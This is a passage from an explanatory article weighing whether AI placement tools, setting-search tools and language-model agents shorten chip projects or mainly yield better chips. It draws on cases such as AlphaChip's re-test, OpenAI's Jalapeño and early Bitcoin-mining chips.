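| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | 11 hours | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 m | 4,485 mW | 19 minutes | 0.3 |
| Commercial placer (Cadence) | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | 20 minutes | 2.6 |
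| Human expert | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | under 12 hours | – |

Pre-training helped a great deal, so Goldie and colleagues were right that leaving it out was unfair. But the commercial placer still used 30% less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip and finished about 190 times sooner. Elsewhere, the commercial placer had the least wire in eight of nine tests, and human experts beat AlphaChip on five of the six larger ones. AlphaChip did better on some measures, such as total timing violation, which was smaller than simulated annealing's in six of the nine tests.

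Goldie and colleagues had also objected to comparisons with commercial software released years after their paper, so Cheng and colleagues used the 2019 version of the Cadence placer to lay out a small processor at 7 nm. The resulting layout used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's, though its timing was slightly worse.

Computing cost matters little. At Google's cloud prices, the 64-hour AlphaChip run comes to about $2,100 and the annealing run to $36. The AlphaChip figure is roughly the cost of one day of an engineer's time in the 2001 roadmap. A team under time pressure would care more that AlphaChip sometimes failed to converge on a solution. With the same settings on the same machine, one run could succeed and the next fail, and a failure sets the team back by days.

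The re-test doesn't show how well AlphaChip works at Google. Cheng and colleagues were evaluating the 2021 method, so they didn't use the better standard-cell placer that Google now recommends. They also didn't test any of Google's AI processors, which AlphaChip was trained on. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind test from May 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks from these processors without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks and lost on four, and beat another on 15 and lost on one. It came first more often than the human experts did. Nobody outside Google can repeat this test, and the commercial tools' licences prevented Google from publishing a direct comparison.

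Both results could be true if AlphaChip works well on blocks like those it was trained on and poorly on others. But its claimed advantage was that training on some chips carries over to new ones, and on public designs it has not carried over well enough to beat older software in quality or speed. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction outside Google as of November 2025, though Goldie and colleagues cite a replication by another team inside the company.

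### A better score is not always a better chip

The choice between stopping early and searching longer depends partly on how well AlphaChip's score predicts the quality of the finished layout. Of the six methods tried on the four-core processor, simulated annealing had the best score and the human expert had the worst. After full layout, the human's version had less wire than the annealed one and the best timing of all six.

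Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip's scores with the final results for 30 layouts of one small processor. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two always agreed on the order, was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, but less than 0.1 for timing. Goldie and colleagues reply that training often relies on weakly correlated targets, as when a language model learns by predicting the next word. That is a fair defence of the method, but spending more days to improve the score may not improve the chip.

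The score also improves little after a certain point. On a design with 532 macros, one pre-trained network's score improved sharply around the 50th hour but only 4% over the next 125 hours. At 1% of performance per week, a 125-hour delay is equivalent to losing 0.7% of performance, so the extra time was worthwhile only if the 4% gain in score raised the chip's performance by more than that.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes a program that infers from experts' layouts what makes a placement good, instead of relying on a fixed formula. The paper also explains that AlphaChip needs so many practice layouts because its network receives no score until it has placed the last macro, so it learns little from each attempt about which moves were good.

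### Searching over tool settings

DSO.ai from Synopsys and Cerebrus from Cadence instead keep the existing layout software and search for its best settings. These include the target clock speed for synthesis, how tightly to pack the cells and how much effort to spend on each stage. With ten settings and five sensible values for each, there are almost ten million combinations. If one run takes a day, an engineer can try only a few.

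The companies don't publish their full algorithms, but the general procedure is simple. The engineer sets the PPA targets, the range of each setting and a budget of computers, licences and days. The search tool starts many runs at once with different settings and scores the results. It then picks new settings, mostly close to the best ones so far, and repeats until it reaches the target or exhausts the budget. The engineer can save time by stopping at the first layout that meets the targets, or let the search use the whole budget to look for a better chip.

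An example with invented numbers shows why the engineer may keep going. Suppose that 20 runs finish each day and that power varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2%. The table shows how much less power than average the best run to date is likely to use, and subtracts 1% for each week of delay, again weighting power and performance equally.

| Search time | Runs | Expected power saving of best run | Cost of delay | Net gain |
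| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 20 | 3.7% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 5 days | 100 | 5.0% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| 10 days | 200 | 5.5% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 50 days | 1,000 | 6.5% | 7.1% | −0.7% |

The best time to stop is after about five days. If the runs were ten times as fast, the best time would still be after about four days, and the expected power saving would rise from 5.0% to 6.3%. As with design size, a faster tool mainly improves the chip rather than shortening the schedule, because the best stopping time depends mostly on the cost of delay. A real search tool learns from earlier runs, so it would find good settings sooner than this random search.

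These tools are advertised as both saving time and improving the chip. AnandTech ran a 2021 headline that Cerebrus could optimise PPA in hours instead of months. Goldie and colleagues cite a post on Amazon's cloud blog that advertises "Lower Power and Faster Time-to-Market" from DSO.ai. In 2016, Kahng and colleagues had hoped that machine learning could save time by predicting the best settings in advance, so that engineers could run the layout flow once instead of many times.

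The evidence from actual projects is thinner. Tyson, in *Nvidia Tech Uses AI to Optimize Chip Designs up to 30X Faster*, reported in 2023 that customers had used DSO.ai for 100 commercial tapeouts. That figure shows that chipmakers trust the tool, but it doesn't measure what they gained from it. According to Synopsys, the tool relieves engineers of repetitive work, leaving them more time for innovation. If so, customers are putting the saved labour into the product, as they did with earlier tools. The 30-fold speed-up in Tyson's headline is for Nvidia's placement software, and a faster program shortens a project only if engineers were waiting for it.

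### What companies reported after using the tools

Some companies have also used AI to improve small circuits that are repeated many times on a chip. Nvidia said in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning program had designed a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than a leading EDA tool's, at the same speed. The search took more than 32,000 hours of GPU time. Nvidia's H100 AI processor contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed this way. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve code, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication. Google put the simplified circuit into the design of a forthcoming AI processor. Both companies improved circuits that engineers had optimised for years, and neither claimed that its chip would be ready sooner.

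Google has the largest set of deployments. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits AlphaChip with layouts in three generations of Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI processors Google designs for its data centres. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* gives the gains as reductions in wire compared with human experts' layouts. The table lists what each company reported.

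| Product | What the AI did | Reported gain | Did the product ship earlier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google TPU v5e, taped out August 2020 | Placed 10 blocks | PPA: 3.2% less wire | No claim |
| Google TPU v5p, taped out September 2021 | Placed 15 blocks | PPA: a wider margin over human experts than in v5e | No claim |
| Google Trillium TPU, taped out October 2022 | Placed 25 blocks | PPA: 6.2% less wire | No claim |
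| Google Axion server processor, 2024 | Placed 7 blocks | None given | No claim |
| MediaTek's most advanced chips | Placed blocks with a modified AlphaChip | Calendar time: "accelerate" development | Implied, without figures |
| 100 tapeouts by DSO.ai customers | Searched tool settings | Engineer effort | No overall figure |
| Nvidia H100 | Designed small arithmetic circuits | PPA: smaller circuits | No claim |
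| Forthcoming Google TPU | Simplified an arithmetic circuit | PPA: fewer bits | No claim |

Using less wire brings a modest gain. In the re-test, the pre-trained AlphaChip's layout of the four-core processor had 43% more wire than the commercial placer's but used only 3% more power. If TPU blocks behave similarly, 6.2% less wire would save well under 1% of their power. Shorter wires can also improve timing, and even a small power saving is worth having in a processor that Google runs in large numbers.

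Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, wrote in September 2024 that AlphaChip had "accelerated and optimized chip design", according to *Updates Spark Uproar* in Communications of the ACM. But the tapeout dates that Goldie and colleagues list don't show that design got faster. The first three TPUs in their table taped out at 13-month intervals, while the number of blocks that AlphaChip placed rose from 10 to 25. Two intervals are weak evidence, especially since overlapping projects can tape out at a steady pace even if each one becomes shorter.

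The need to win the TPU engineers' trust also delayed the tool's use. Goldie and colleagues say this took them a long time, even after AlphaChip's layouts had scored better than the human ones. The engineers had to deliver an efficient and reliable chip, and a new layout method could have made it less efficient or less reliable.

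## Do language-model agents shorten chip projects?

AlphaChip and DSO.ai work on layout, but verification takes more labour than any other step. Since 2025, EDA companies, chipmakers and university groups have been using agents to do some of the verification and write some of the RTL. An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, runs software tools, reads their output and chooses the next step.

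### The propose-and-check loop

The model proposes RTL code, a test or a bug fix, and a conventional tool such as a simulator checks it. If the check fails, the model reads the tool's report and tries again, until the check passes or an engineer steps in. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 40 systems, describes a fast loop inside a slow one. In the fast loop, a compiler lists syntax errors and the model corrects them. In the slow loop, a simulator runs the code, and the model searches the recorded signals for the cause of any wrong result.

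Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) published part of such a search in *Design Conductor*. Their company, Verkor, had its agent write a small processor and compare every value the processor stored in a register with the value from a trusted simulator. One of the first values was wrong. The agent converted the recorded signals into a table, searched it with a short script and traced the fault to a jump instruction. When the processor jumped, it had already fetched the next instruction in memory, which it should have discarded but instead executed. The agent reported the faulty logic and the fix it needed.

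Synopsys' agents work similarly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. When a test fails, one agent groups the error messages, forms a hypothesis and checks it against the recorded signals. It then edits the RTL to show that the fix works and lists the changes. Engineers set the limits and approve the results at the main checkpoints. No vendor has explained when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer.

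The loop enforces only the requirements in the specification. Krishna and colleagues had to specify a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, because without it the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much worse.

### The products

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate the market for design software, and all three now sell or are testing agents that run their existing tools. Cadence launched ChipStack in February 2026 for RTL design, verification and debugging. Early users include Nvidia, Qualcomm and Altera. In September Cadence (2026) added an agent that writes RTL from a specification, which Honda is evaluating for car chips. Synopsys announced its AgentEngineer products in the same month. It reported more than 50 customer engagements and planned to make the products generally available at the end of 2026. Siemens launched its Fuse agent,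 which coordinates at least nine of the company's tools, in March. Siemens has promised that later releases will include loops in which the agent checks its own work.

Cadence and Synopsys each claim to have reached level 5, the top of an autonomy scale that the company wrote itself. Cadence describes its demonstration as "bounded Level 5 in one domain".

Cadence and Synopsys are also preparing language models specialised for chip design. Tom's Hardware's *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models* reports early access for selected customers in the fourth quarter of 2026. Synopsys is developing GPT-Synopsys with OpenAI, and they have given no release date. *OpenAI, Synopsys team up to build GPT model for AI-powered chip design* (Raj, 2026) describes a plan in which engineers would set targets for PPA, timing or verification, and agents would run the tools until a result was ready for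 review.

Cadence says one validation loop in a deployment at Nvidia became more than 40 times as fast, falling from five weeks to under a day. Synopsys claims speedups of up to 50 times for RTL validation. Fujitsu reported a productivity gain of 10 to 30% from using Synopsys' agents to write RTL. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, a review published in September 2026, found that all the speed figures came from the vendors or their customers and often measured different things against different baselines.

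### How much of a schedule can agents reach?

Agents suit verification because RTL and tests are code, and a simulator quickly shows whether a test has passed. Debugging is the largest single target, since Siemens EDA's surveys put verification at 49% of project time and debugging at 47% of verification work. If the two figures can be multiplied, debugging takes about 23% of a project, or a little over four months of an 18-month design.

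The table applies some of the claims to a project like Tesla's, with 18 months of design and another 11 until the company had a qualified chip. It assumes that each gain holds for the whole project and that nothing else changes.

| Gain | Months saved | Design time, months | Time to a qualified chip, months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 18 | 29 |
| Debugging 25 to 40% shorter (Synopsys, early evaluations) | 1.0 to 1.7 | 16.3 to 17.0 | 27.3 to 28.0 |
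| From specification to verified RTL in half the time, 2.5 months instead of five (Synopsys) | 2.5 | 15.5 | 26.5 |
| All verification 50 times as fast | 8.6 | 9.4 | 20.4 |

The two moderate claims would shorten the time to a qualified chip by less than a tenth. The last row, which is close to the limit for instant verification, applies a figure for one kind of task to everything verification engineers do. Their work also includes planning tests, deciding what counts as correct behaviour and preparing the environment in which the agents work. *UCAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent that verifies single blocks, notes that engineers still have to break very large industrial designs into modules and configure the workflow by hand.

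Gains are harder to find after RTL. Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that some layout tools run for days to weeks, and that an agent may wait hours to days for one result. An agent waits as long as an engineer would, though it can run several experiments at once and keep working overnight. A layout also rarely passes or fails outright, because engineers have to weigh power against speed and area.

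Paul Cunningham, also of Cadence, said the cost of running agents had "really started to explode", which is one reason Cadence is training its own models. Companies therefore have to weigh the engineering time agents save against rising computing costs.

### Designs taken to layout

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to what agents can do on a real chip. A system called MAGE passed 95% of the tests on VerilogEval, a set of short coding problems, but 37% on the harder problems in *ChipBench* (2026). Complete designs are better evidence, and researchers have published several in the past year.

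After the processor, Verkor gave a newer version of its agent a much larger task. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes the result, an accelerator that compresses a language model's working memory and computes with it in compressed form. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had agents design an analog-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number. *From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which students had language models write the RTL and corrected it using design tools.

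| Design | Size | Time | Human input | Furthest point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor core (Verkor) | 0.003 mm² on a 7 nm process | 12 hours | A 219-word specification | Layout |
| AI accelerator (Verkor) | 5.7 mm² at 16 nm, estimated | 80 hours | About a page of instructions, the algorithm and software for it | FPGA layout, tested in simulation |
| Analog-to-digital converter (Yoshioka) | 0.036 mm² at 130 nm | 19 hours | A specification, an older design and standard comments | Layout, tested in simulation |
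| Two student designs based on one small processor (Mirfasihi and colleagues) | 2,392 and 6,492 cells at 130 nm | Four phases of about a month | Student teams with mentors | Sent for fabrication |

Even the accelerator is tiny compared with the AI processors in data centres, which cover hundreds of square millimetres. Verkor's first processor was laid out with ASAP7, an academic model of a 7 nm process that no factory runs. The processor reached 1.48 GHz, short of the specified 1.6 GHz. Krishna and colleagues also saw the models reason about RTL as if a chip ran the lines of code one after another. In one case the agent concluded that fewer dependent lines would make the circuit faster. Such errors eventually showed up in timing reports, but each one used up time and computing.

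The accelerator is more impressive because the agent also worked out the architecture. Verification and getting signals to arrive on time were the most expensive parts, as they are for human teams. Krishna and colleagues would have liked to run the full test on 32,000 tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes), but a shortage of simulation servers limited it to 64. They called human review "the major bottleneck".

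Yoshioka's experiment gives the best view of how an agent debugs. The converter needed a signal quality of 60 decibels, and the agent's circuit reached 66.0 before layout. The figure fell to 57.7 once the simulation included the wiring's electrical effects. The agent removed one kind of effect at a time until performance recovered, and found that longer wires to some capacitors were disturbing the signal. It then wrote a small model of the converter and used it to predict that a new arrangement would reach 63.9 decibels. The full simulation gave 63.6.

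But the agent had first reported 67.0 decibels for the faulty layout because one of its tools treated the interference between wires as harmless. The design would have passed if nobody had checked. A separate supervising agent, which recalculated every result, helped expose the mistake. Yoshioka concluded that verification independent of the design agent was essential, which means that the checking work grows with the amount agents produce.

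Having the older design also mattered a lot. The agent given that design finished in 19 hours without further help. Another agent, working from the specification and a prescribed procedure, took 27 hours, and its design used 1.6 times the area. A third, given only the specification, never passed signoff, despite four pieces of advice from a human designer and help from a stronger model. When the stronger model corrected one fault, another appeared. None of the simulations included noise or the small random differences between manufactured transistors.

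Yoshioka used an open process because factories share the data for commercial processes under confidentiality agreements, so designers can't send it to a language model on someone else's servers. On a commercial 65 nm process, he tested models that ran on university computers. The better one, Kimi K3, completed five of six tasks. Both it and the other model he reports on, MiniMax M3, failed the debugging task, which required working out a fault from its symptoms. Some chip companies may get around the confidentiality restriction with special contracts or their own servers, but agents would have to be good at debugging to shorten a project by much.

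The student competition tests whether agents let less experienced people design chips. Of the 604 participants, 69% had never used Verilog, the main language for RTL. Teams extended a common processor with a circuit of their own, and two winning designs, one for encryption and one for communication with other chips, met the factory's layout rules. Only 22 of the 108 teams finished all four phases. Mirfasihi and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, so the competition doesn't show how much the language models helped. It also doesn't show whether they made design faster, because the monthly phases were fixed.

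Other projects tested their designs on FPGAs. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) describes a generated system, including a processor, that ran at 50 MHz and used 731 logic modules, half as many as a comparable system built around an existing open-source core. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents extended a simple processor and measured each version on a board. A person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

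In December 2025 Zang and colleagues wrote that no language-model agent had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tapeout without human help. Agents have since produced larger designs, but still none has done this.

### What have chip companies reported?

The clearest claim of an earlier tapeout comes from OpenAI, which designed its first AI processor, Jalapeño, with the chipmaker Broadcom and made heavy use of its own models. OpenAI says the chip went from initial design to tapeout in nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. Roach (2026) writes in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that this is half the typical development time.

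Nine months is half of Tesla's 18, which is also the low end of the 18 to 36 months that Krishna and colleagues give for leading-edge chips. It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to AI. Broadcom is an experienced designer of such chips and presumably brought proven blocks and methods. There is no similar project without AI to compare with, and the figure could change by months depending on when "initial design" is taken to start. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since it will share the revenue from GPT-Synopsys.

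Customers would see a smaller gain than the design team. OpenAI had sample chips running real workloads in June 2026 and expected small deployments around the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. Given the usual manufacturing and packaging times, tapeout probably came no later than February, so at least nine months would pass between tapeout and the first deployments. The design itself also took nine months. If it would otherwise have taken 18, OpenAI cut the design time by half but the whole wait by only a third, from 27 months to 18.

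OpenAI also used its models to improve Jalapeño, and reported in November 2026 that they had made the logic in two kinds of the chip's compute units 13% and 10% smaller. *KI optimiert KI-Chips*, an article on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, adds that tests on the finished chip confirmed the improvements, but that the savings apply to those blocks and not to the area of the whole chip.

AMD's case is mainly a claim about quality rather than speed. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL for parts of a forthcoming AMD graphics processor and improved their PPA by up to 14%. OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in under five months, so the year is an estimate of how long engineers would have needed for the same improvement. AMD has already put some of the changes into a design that it sent for manufacturing, but there is no claim that the processor will arrive sooner.

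Nvidia has reported the largest saving on a single task. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that AI converted a library of standard cells for a new process in one night, a job that had taken eight engineers ten months. How much this shortens a chip project depends on whether other work has to wait for the library. Layout can't begin without it, but one group can prepare the library while others write and verify the RTL. Dally also said that Nvidia was still "a long way" from having AI design a whole graphics processor.

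No company seems to have reported designing a chip with a smaller team. Altera cites about a tenfold improvement in verification effort "in some areas". Socionext, a Japanese custom-chip designer, is using Cadence's agents for the layout of a large 3 nm chip and expects up to five times the productivity. It wants its engineers to spend the time saved on "higher-value design decisions". Honda still calls its chips' long development cycle a major challenge.

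There are more signs of additional verification. Synopsys claims its agents raise test coverage by 20% as well as saving time, and Cadence says each engineer using ChipStack can run hundreds of simulations. Verkor's agent wrote 918,000 tests for one small circuit that adds and subtracts. The computing for that job cost about twice as much as the computing for designing the entire first processor.

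A company can have good reason to use the time agents save for more verification. Suppose agents save two months and a respin takes five, including the search for the fault. Using the two months for verification gets the team to working silicon sooner on average than taping out early only if it avoids more than 0.4 respins per project. That is a lot, but projects now average about one respin or more, and each also costs money.

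None of these companies has said that agents let it design a larger chip than planned. That would be hard to establish, because companies usually fix a chip's size at the start of a project and most of these agents are less than a year old.

### Months, or bigger projects?

Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with agents will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, expects development cycles to fall to about a third of today's length, with many projects taking six to nine months. Chen, a senior architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, bases his forecast on project reviews. He reports that design problems that used to take weeks, or even three months, now often take days.

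By Amdahl's law, agents working ten times as fast as people would have to do 93% of the work on a project to achieve the forecast sixfold speed-up, from 18 months to three, and 74% to achieve Chen's threefold speed-up. Verification alone is too small a share of the project for either. Agents would also have to speed up architecture and layout, and in layout Knoth's customers wait days for a tool to finish. Krishna and colleagues accept this argument and say that agents must cover the whole path to tapeout. If Chen's six to nine months include manufacturing, the target is harder still, since fabrication, packaging and testing take four to six months on an advanced process. He does expect production constraints to become visible much sooner.

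Others expect companies to use the saved effort for better or more numerous chips. According to the announcement of GPT-Synopsys, design teams will evaluate more options and deliver more sophisticated products. Cadence reports that RTL from its agent takes 24% less area and 18% less power than RTL from a general language model. Krishna and colleagues, who forecast shorter projects, also expect many more of them. They expect a team of 100 people to split into small groups, each taking a different product from idea to layout, and think that chips for small markets will become worth designing.

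How far either forecast comes true could depend on human review. Krishna and colleagues' only remedy for the review bottleneck was to have designers think through the main constraints before the agent starts. Software companies have met the same bottleneck and responded by letting AI do more of the reviewing. Chipmakers will probably be slower to do that, because they can't correct a mistake in a manufactured chip with an update. If people still have to check each design carefully, larger chips and more projects will take up review time that could otherwise have brought a tapeout forward.

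## When speed is worth more than size, do designers choose speed?

If chip companies build larger chips because a week's delay costs them little, companies that lose much more from a delay should choose shorter projects. For each week of delay, the first makers of Bitcoin-mining chips lost several times the 1% in the roadmap's rule of thumb. Makers of AI processors are now trying to release a new one every year, and the American military has paid researchers to cut design time.

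### Bitcoin-mining chips

Bitcoin, a digital currency, pays new coins to people whose computers win a guessing game called mining. For each guess, a computer runs some data twice through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit number called a hash, and wins if the final hash is below a set limit. The system adjusts the limit every 2,016 wins so that somebody wins about every ten minutes, however many machines take part, so each machine earns less when competitors add faster ones.

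Bitcoin mining became 13.7% harder every two weeks on average between 2009 and 2017, according to Taylor (2017). At that rate, a machine earns 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months and 25% in the next three, so starting three months late loses more than half of them. Each week of delay costs about 6% of the earnings. In the model of size against delay, raising the loss per week of delay from 1% to 6% shortens the best design time from 50 weeks to about eight.

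ASICMiner, which three Chinese founders started in early July 2012, came close to that. It finished a first layout in early August, raised about $160,000 from online investors by the end of the month, fixed the chip's specification on 22 September and taped out shortly afterwards, after about three months of design. It had working machines by 14 February 2013, seven and a half months after it started. The match with the model is partly luck, because the exponent of 0.5 describes processor performance and the 13.7% is an average over eight years.

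ASICMiner's chip was simple. SHA-256 repeats one basic operation 64 times, with a different constant each time. Designers had already built mining circuits on FPGAs, typically with separate hardware for each repetition so that the circuit finished a guess on every clock tick. ASICMiner's chip worked the same way. Its engineers could make most of the circuit by copying one small piece, and the company put 64 identical chips on a board. The chips used a 130 nm process, while the graphics processors they competed with used 28 nm.

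Taylor says the first companies wanted a working design, "not necessarily optimal", as quickly as possible. A wasteful design was acceptable because even a poor mining chip was far better than anything else available. ASICMiner's chip used about a fortieth as much energy per guess as a leading graphics processor.

Butterfly Labs had announced its chips first, in June 2012, and tried a harder design with 16 hashing circuits on a 65 nm process. The masks alone cost about $500,000. The company planned to ship in November 2012, but the chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, and its engineers had to redesign every machine that used it. Clearing the backlog of orders took nearly a year. Avalon, which designed a single hashing circuit on a 110 nm process, delivered its first machine on 30 January 2013.

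Designers went back to slower design methods almost at once. By mid-2013 new mining chips had to beat other mining chips, and owners switched off machines whose electricity cost more than they earned. BitFury released a fully custom 55 nm chip that used 0.8 watts for every billion guesses per second, compared with about 7.6 for ASICMiner's chip. It was more efficient than some 28 nm chips that came out months later, and two of the companies that made them went out of business, partly because of BitFury's head start.

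Hand design of this kind takes much longer, yet designers of mining chips chose speed over it for only about one generation. diyhpl.us' *ASIC design for mining* gives weeks or months for a digital chip and 6 to 12 months for a simple analog one, but says that every competitive mining chip is analog. The extra work is worthwhile because SHA-256 never changes, so a better circuit doesn't become obsolete when customers want something new. Proto, a mining hardware developer, says on its blog that work on a chip now often starts years before the foundry delivers it, and that one mistake at tapeout can cost tens of millions of dollars.

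### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a much larger chip, built for inference, which means running AI models that have already been trained. OpenAI (2026) believes it went from "initial design" to tapeout faster than any other high-performance custom chip, in nine months. Later accounts describe what those nine months covered.

| Date | Event | Months since hiring began |
| --- | --- | --- |
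| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | 0 |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | about 5 |
| February 2025 | Engineers start writing RTL | 7 |
| November 2025 | Tapeout | 16 |
| May 2026 | First chips arrive | 22 |
| End of 2026 | First planned deployment | 29 |
| End of 2027 | Most of the planned production | about 41 |

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives the hiring date and the production schedule. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the architecture date, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the RTL, tapeout and first-chip dates.

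The nine months run from the first RTL to tapeout. The design took about 16 months counted from the start of hiring, which is how the 18 months for Tesla's first self-driving chip were counted. Richard Ho, who runs hardware at OpenAI, told Roach that the old norm was 18 months to two years, but it isn't clear whether that includes architecture work. If it does, OpenAI saved between two and eight months, not nine or more.

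The chips are very different in size, though. Tesla's had 250 million gates on a 14 nm process. Jalapeño uses a 3 nm process, and Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates from a photograph that its main die covers about 840 mm², almost the reticle limit. OpenAI had the usual reason to hurry, since it was paying other companies for processors, but it designed a far larger chip than Tesla's in roughly the same time. Two projects eight years apart can't establish a trend, but the comparison looks more like the old pattern of bigger chips instead of shorter schedules than the nine-month figure does.

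Repetition and higher-level design tools helped keep the work manageable. The die contains 64 copies of one slice, each a processor core with its own share of memory. Engineers wrote more than half of the core in XLS, Google's open-source language and tools for designing hardware at a higher level than ordinary RTL. Ho says most of the RTL was new and the main die reused only some interface blocks, so reuse explains less of the speed than Broadcom's habit of sharing logic between customers might suggest.

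Broadcom did much of the physical design and handled manufacturing. OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), but that figure probably leaves out Broadcom's engineers.

OpenAI also cut the chip's scope. Ho's team avoided 3D stacking, which puts dies on top of each other, and co-packaged optics, which brings optical links into the chip's package. The chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for that, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The team used standard EDA tools for the last checks before tapeout because Ho saw no real alternative.

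Rushing to tapeout also made the first version less efficient than it could have been. A second version, which was in the factory in August 2026, delivers about 25% more performance per watt, a gain worth about 22 weeks by the 1%-a-week rule. But OpenAI could use the first chips to develop its software while the factory made the better ones.

Even so, OpenAI measured Jalapeño at 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak throughput per watt of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, and they estimate that the two chips produce about the same output per dollar, although Rubin used a software technique to speed it up and Jalapeño did not.

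OpenAI also used some of the time it saved to improve the chip's quality. Its engineers made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome. Its models made one multiplier circuit 56% better than a human baseline and helped fit some circuitry into a region of the chip that would otherwise have been too small for it.

With these dates, customers save a little less than the one-third that OpenAI's June announcement suggested. The first deployment should come about 22 months after engineers started writing RTL. With an 18-month design it would have taken 31 months, so the wait is 29% shorter. Measured to the end of 2027, when most of the chips are due, the wait is 21% shorter.

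### Yearly releases and overlapping teams

The makers of AI processors also want to release chips more often. In *The Integrated Design Challenge*, a report on an industry panel hosted by the EDA company Synopsys, Sorber (2025) says the refresh cycle for IP blocks has shortened from three or four years to 12 to 18 months. Companies are also trying to produce variants of a chip in months by recombining dies and changing firmware. These are vendors' accounts. The table compares what five companies announced with what they delivered.

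| Company | Announced | Delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | A new AI processor every year | Blackwell, then an improved Blackwell, then Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026 |
| Google | No fixed pace | TPU tapeouts in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022 |
| Meta | Its own AI processors | Chips for ranking posts and adverts, but a wider programme that Shan and colleagues say hasn't got off the ground |
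| Tesla | AI5 in cars in the second half of 2025 | Tapeout in April 2026, with volume production likely in 2027 |
| OpenAI with Broadcom | First racks in the second half of 2026, 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 | Samples in May 2026, with first deployment planned for the end of the year |

Nvidia has roughly kept its promise, but it introduces a new architecture only about every two years, with an improved version in between. Google's TPUs reached customers much later than their tapeout dates suggest. Google announced Trillium in May 2024, 19 months after tapeout. Meta and Tesla have had more money and time than ASICMiner, but neither has kept to the pace it wanted.

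A company can release a chip every year even if each one takes longer than a year to develop, because projects can overlap. Nvidia finished Rubin's tapeout in October 2025 and started shipping it ten months later. If the design took 18 to 36 months, the range that Krishna and colleagues give for leading-edge chips, the whole project lasted 28 to 46 months. To release one such chip a year, a company needs between two and four projects under way at any time.

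OpenAI is already overlapping its chip projects. In August 2026 it was preparing Jalapeño for deployment, was well into developing a second generation and had started on a third, according to Business Today's *OpenAI reveals how Jalapeño Chip performs, wider deployment coming in 2027*. The second chip was already heading for tapeout three months after the first Jalapeño chips arrived, so OpenAI must have settled much of its design before it could measure the first. Overlapping projects need more engineers, and the team loses some of what it could learn by waiting.

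Ho doubts that OpenAI will run such fast projects back to back. He told Roach that new technologies won't be ready in time, and that he doesn't want to tape out a chip that is only 2% better because it wouldn't be worth replacing the chips already in use. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization* (2018) similarly says that expensive masks and long lead times prevent fast, incremental improvement of specialised data-centre chips. A buyer who pays a large fixed cost for each new chip wants fewer, bigger upgrades, so faster design might lead a company to put more into each generation instead of releasing generations more often.

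### DARPA's attempts to buy speed

The American military has also had good reasons to want chips sooner. Its designers needed about two and a half years to design and fabricate a custom chip, so they often bought general-purpose chips and wrote software for them instead. *Circuit Realization at Faster Timescales*, from the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, explains that this was quicker but the chips used more power, which matters on a small aircraft or for a soldier carrying batteries. In effect, these designers chose speed over quality by buying chips instead of designing them.

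In 2015 DARPA started the CRAFT programme, with about $30 million over a little more than three years (DARPA 2015), to cut design time from 130 weeks to about 30. Kahng and colleagues describe the target as a 100-week reduction for mixed-signal chips, which combine analog and digital circuits, with no loss of performance at a given power. They called this a "moonshot" because, at 1% a week, 100 weeks are equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain in performance. Their chart of the steps from 130 weeks to 30 is a hypothesis and doesn't record actual projects.

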